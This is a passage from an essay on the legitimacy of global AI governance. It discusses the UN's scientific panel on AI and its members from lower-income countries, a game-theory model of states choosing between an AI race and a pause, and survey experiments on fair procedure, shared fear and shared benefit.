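The scientific panel gives lower-income countries their clearest role. The UN received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, and Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 people to the General Assembly. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists their countries, and by the World Bank's classification, 23 of the experts are from high-income countries and 17 from lower-income ones, including Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Uganda, Pakistan and Nigeria. Lower-income countries have well over three-quarters of the world's people, so they are still under-represented by population. But no comparable group of experts on AI risk has given them such a large share, and certainly none of the open letters has.

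The panel's members serve as individuals, so a Nigerian expert doesn't speak for Nigeria. This protects the panel's independence but limits how much her membership can add to its legitimacy among Nigerians, especially if few of them have heard of her.

The General Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members recorded no vote. Mexico's representative welcomed the range of regions and levels of technological development on the list. Ukraine abstained because its representative saw a possible conflict of interest in the Russian-nominated expert's reported links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

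Ukraine's complaint reflects a difficulty that Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments want assessments that account for political realities, but scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. He argues that an institution loses authority if it fails to balance the two. Choosing experts from many countries makes it easier for governments to accept the panel, but could weaken it if people come to see some members as their governments' agents. Britain's representative asked the members to publish how they will use evidence and handle disagreements, which would help outsiders judge their independence.

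The Global Dialogue brings together governments, companies, academics and campaigners. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026) describes its first meeting, in Geneva, as an attempt to learn whether AI can benefit all of humanity safely and fairly. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026*, had called for the UN to lead on AI and for an inclusive process that ends in action. In November, the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) urged the new co-chairs to organise the second meeting around the panel's findings. If they do, experts from lower-income countries, who hold 17 of the panel's seats, will have some influence over what governments discuss.

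Three wealthy countries, Britain, South Korea and France, hosted the first AI summits, and India then became the first lower-income country to host one. Hosting one of these roughly annual summits lets a country change the emphasis of the meeting but gives it much less influence than a permanent vote. The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio leads, drew on contributions from 33 of the world's almost 200 countries.

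### Shared fear

Fear could make international rules possible by giving every government the same reason to want them. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, test this idea with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others do. Their model has two rival states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. A race carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, which would ruin both states whoever caused it.

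A simplified example shows the reasoning. Suppose a state has a 50% chance of reaching superintelligence first if both pause for safety, and an 80% chance if it races while its rival pauses. Count a safe win as worth 1 and a safe loss as 0, and let C be how bad a catastrophe would be on the same scale. Pausing is worth 0.5. Racing is worth

0.85 × 0.8 − 0.15 × C = 0.68 − 0.15C

The two are equal when C is 1.2, so a government that expects its rival to pause should pause too, out of self-interest, if it considers a catastrophe more than 1.2 times as bad as winning is good. Below that threshold, it should race.

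In the full model, both states pause when their fear is great and race when it is small. At intermediate levels of fear, both may prefer a joint pause but worry that the other will cheat, or the leading state may pause while the one behind tries to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work at the Future of Life Institute, argue that fear is growing and cite the open letters and opinion polls. The polls are less helpful than they suggest, because YouGov found slightly less concern about extinction among Americans in June 2025 than in April 2023, and the model depends on how governments see the danger.

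The model also shows the limits of fear as a source of legitimacy. Its players are two superpowers, which could agree on a stable pause without asking anyone in Africa or Latin America. People there might be glad of the result but still see the agreement as one more decision made without them.

Studies of the public show a similar pattern. In the seven-country experiment, people who saw AI as a risk wanted safer rules but were hardly more likely to want international ones. Jungherr and colleagues found that people who worried more about AI were more supportive of its military use. Fear can make people want action, but that action could be a treaty or an arms programme.

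### Fair procedure

There is better evidence that people accept rules when they consider the process fair. In one of Dellmuth and Tallberg's experiments, people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States read about the procedures and performance of various international organisations. How legitimate they considered an organisation depended partly on what they read about how democratic, fair and effective it was. This is rare experimental evidence from lower-income countries. But the researchers combined the data from all four countries to reduce the influence of any one of them, so the overall result doesn't show whether Filipinos and South Africans care about procedure as much as Germans do.

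Gallego and colleagues found that broad membership and UN leadership made agreements on AI more popular. According to Columbia University's summary, Raviv's multinational study found broad support for rules that are inclusive, enforceable and neutrally administered.

Those three qualities may be hard to combine. Dellmuth and Tallberg found that information about an organisation's authority could make Americans consider it less legitimate, especially if they were not internationalists. An AI agency with the power to inspect laboratories might therefore please people who want enforcement but alienate those who worry about sovereignty. Giving more countries a veto may also slow agreement, which matters if the danger is close. The UN panel warns that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence on AI is clear.

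A fair procedure can help only if people know about it. Having a Nigerian member can't make the UN panel more legitimate to someone in Lagos who has never heard of the panel. In the experiments, the people who learned about an organisation's qualities judged it a moment later.

### Shared benefit

Governments of developing countries ask for a share of AI's benefits more often than for protection from extinction, so offering them a share might make them more willing to accept safety rules. A treaty could, for example, restrict the most dangerous models while giving all members cheap access to safe ones for hospitals and schools.

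Li (2025), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, reports that people surveyed in the United States and China trusted their own government most on AI and the rival government least. Those who saw AI as good for society and supported international cooperation had more trust in a wide range of institutions, including those of the rival country. Li suggests that messages about shared benefits could narrow the gap in trust, but the surveys didn't test such messages, and trusting people may simply be more optimistic about both AI and foreigners.

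Dellmuth and Tallberg find that performance matters for legitimacy, so an international AI institution could gain legitimacy by delivering cheap medical software to poor countries, which would be a visible success. Until it delivers something, however, it can only make promises, and people in lower-income countries may have heard similar promises about vaccines and climate finance.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a promise of shared benefits makes people accept AI safety rules. Researchers could test this by adding features to a conjoint experiment like Lundgren and Tallberg's. Some of the proposals shown to participants would give every country a vote, and others would give votes only to countries with leading AI companies. Some would also guarantee poorer members access to safe AI models. Half the participants would first read a scientist's warning about catastrophe.

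To measure legitimacy, the researchers would then need to ask participants directly whether the institution has a right to make rules for their country, and whether their country should obey a rule they oppose. If the warning made Nigerians want stricter rules, but only a vote for every country made them more willing to obey a rule they opposed, a campaigner seeking a lasting treaty would do better to work on the voting system than on another open letter.
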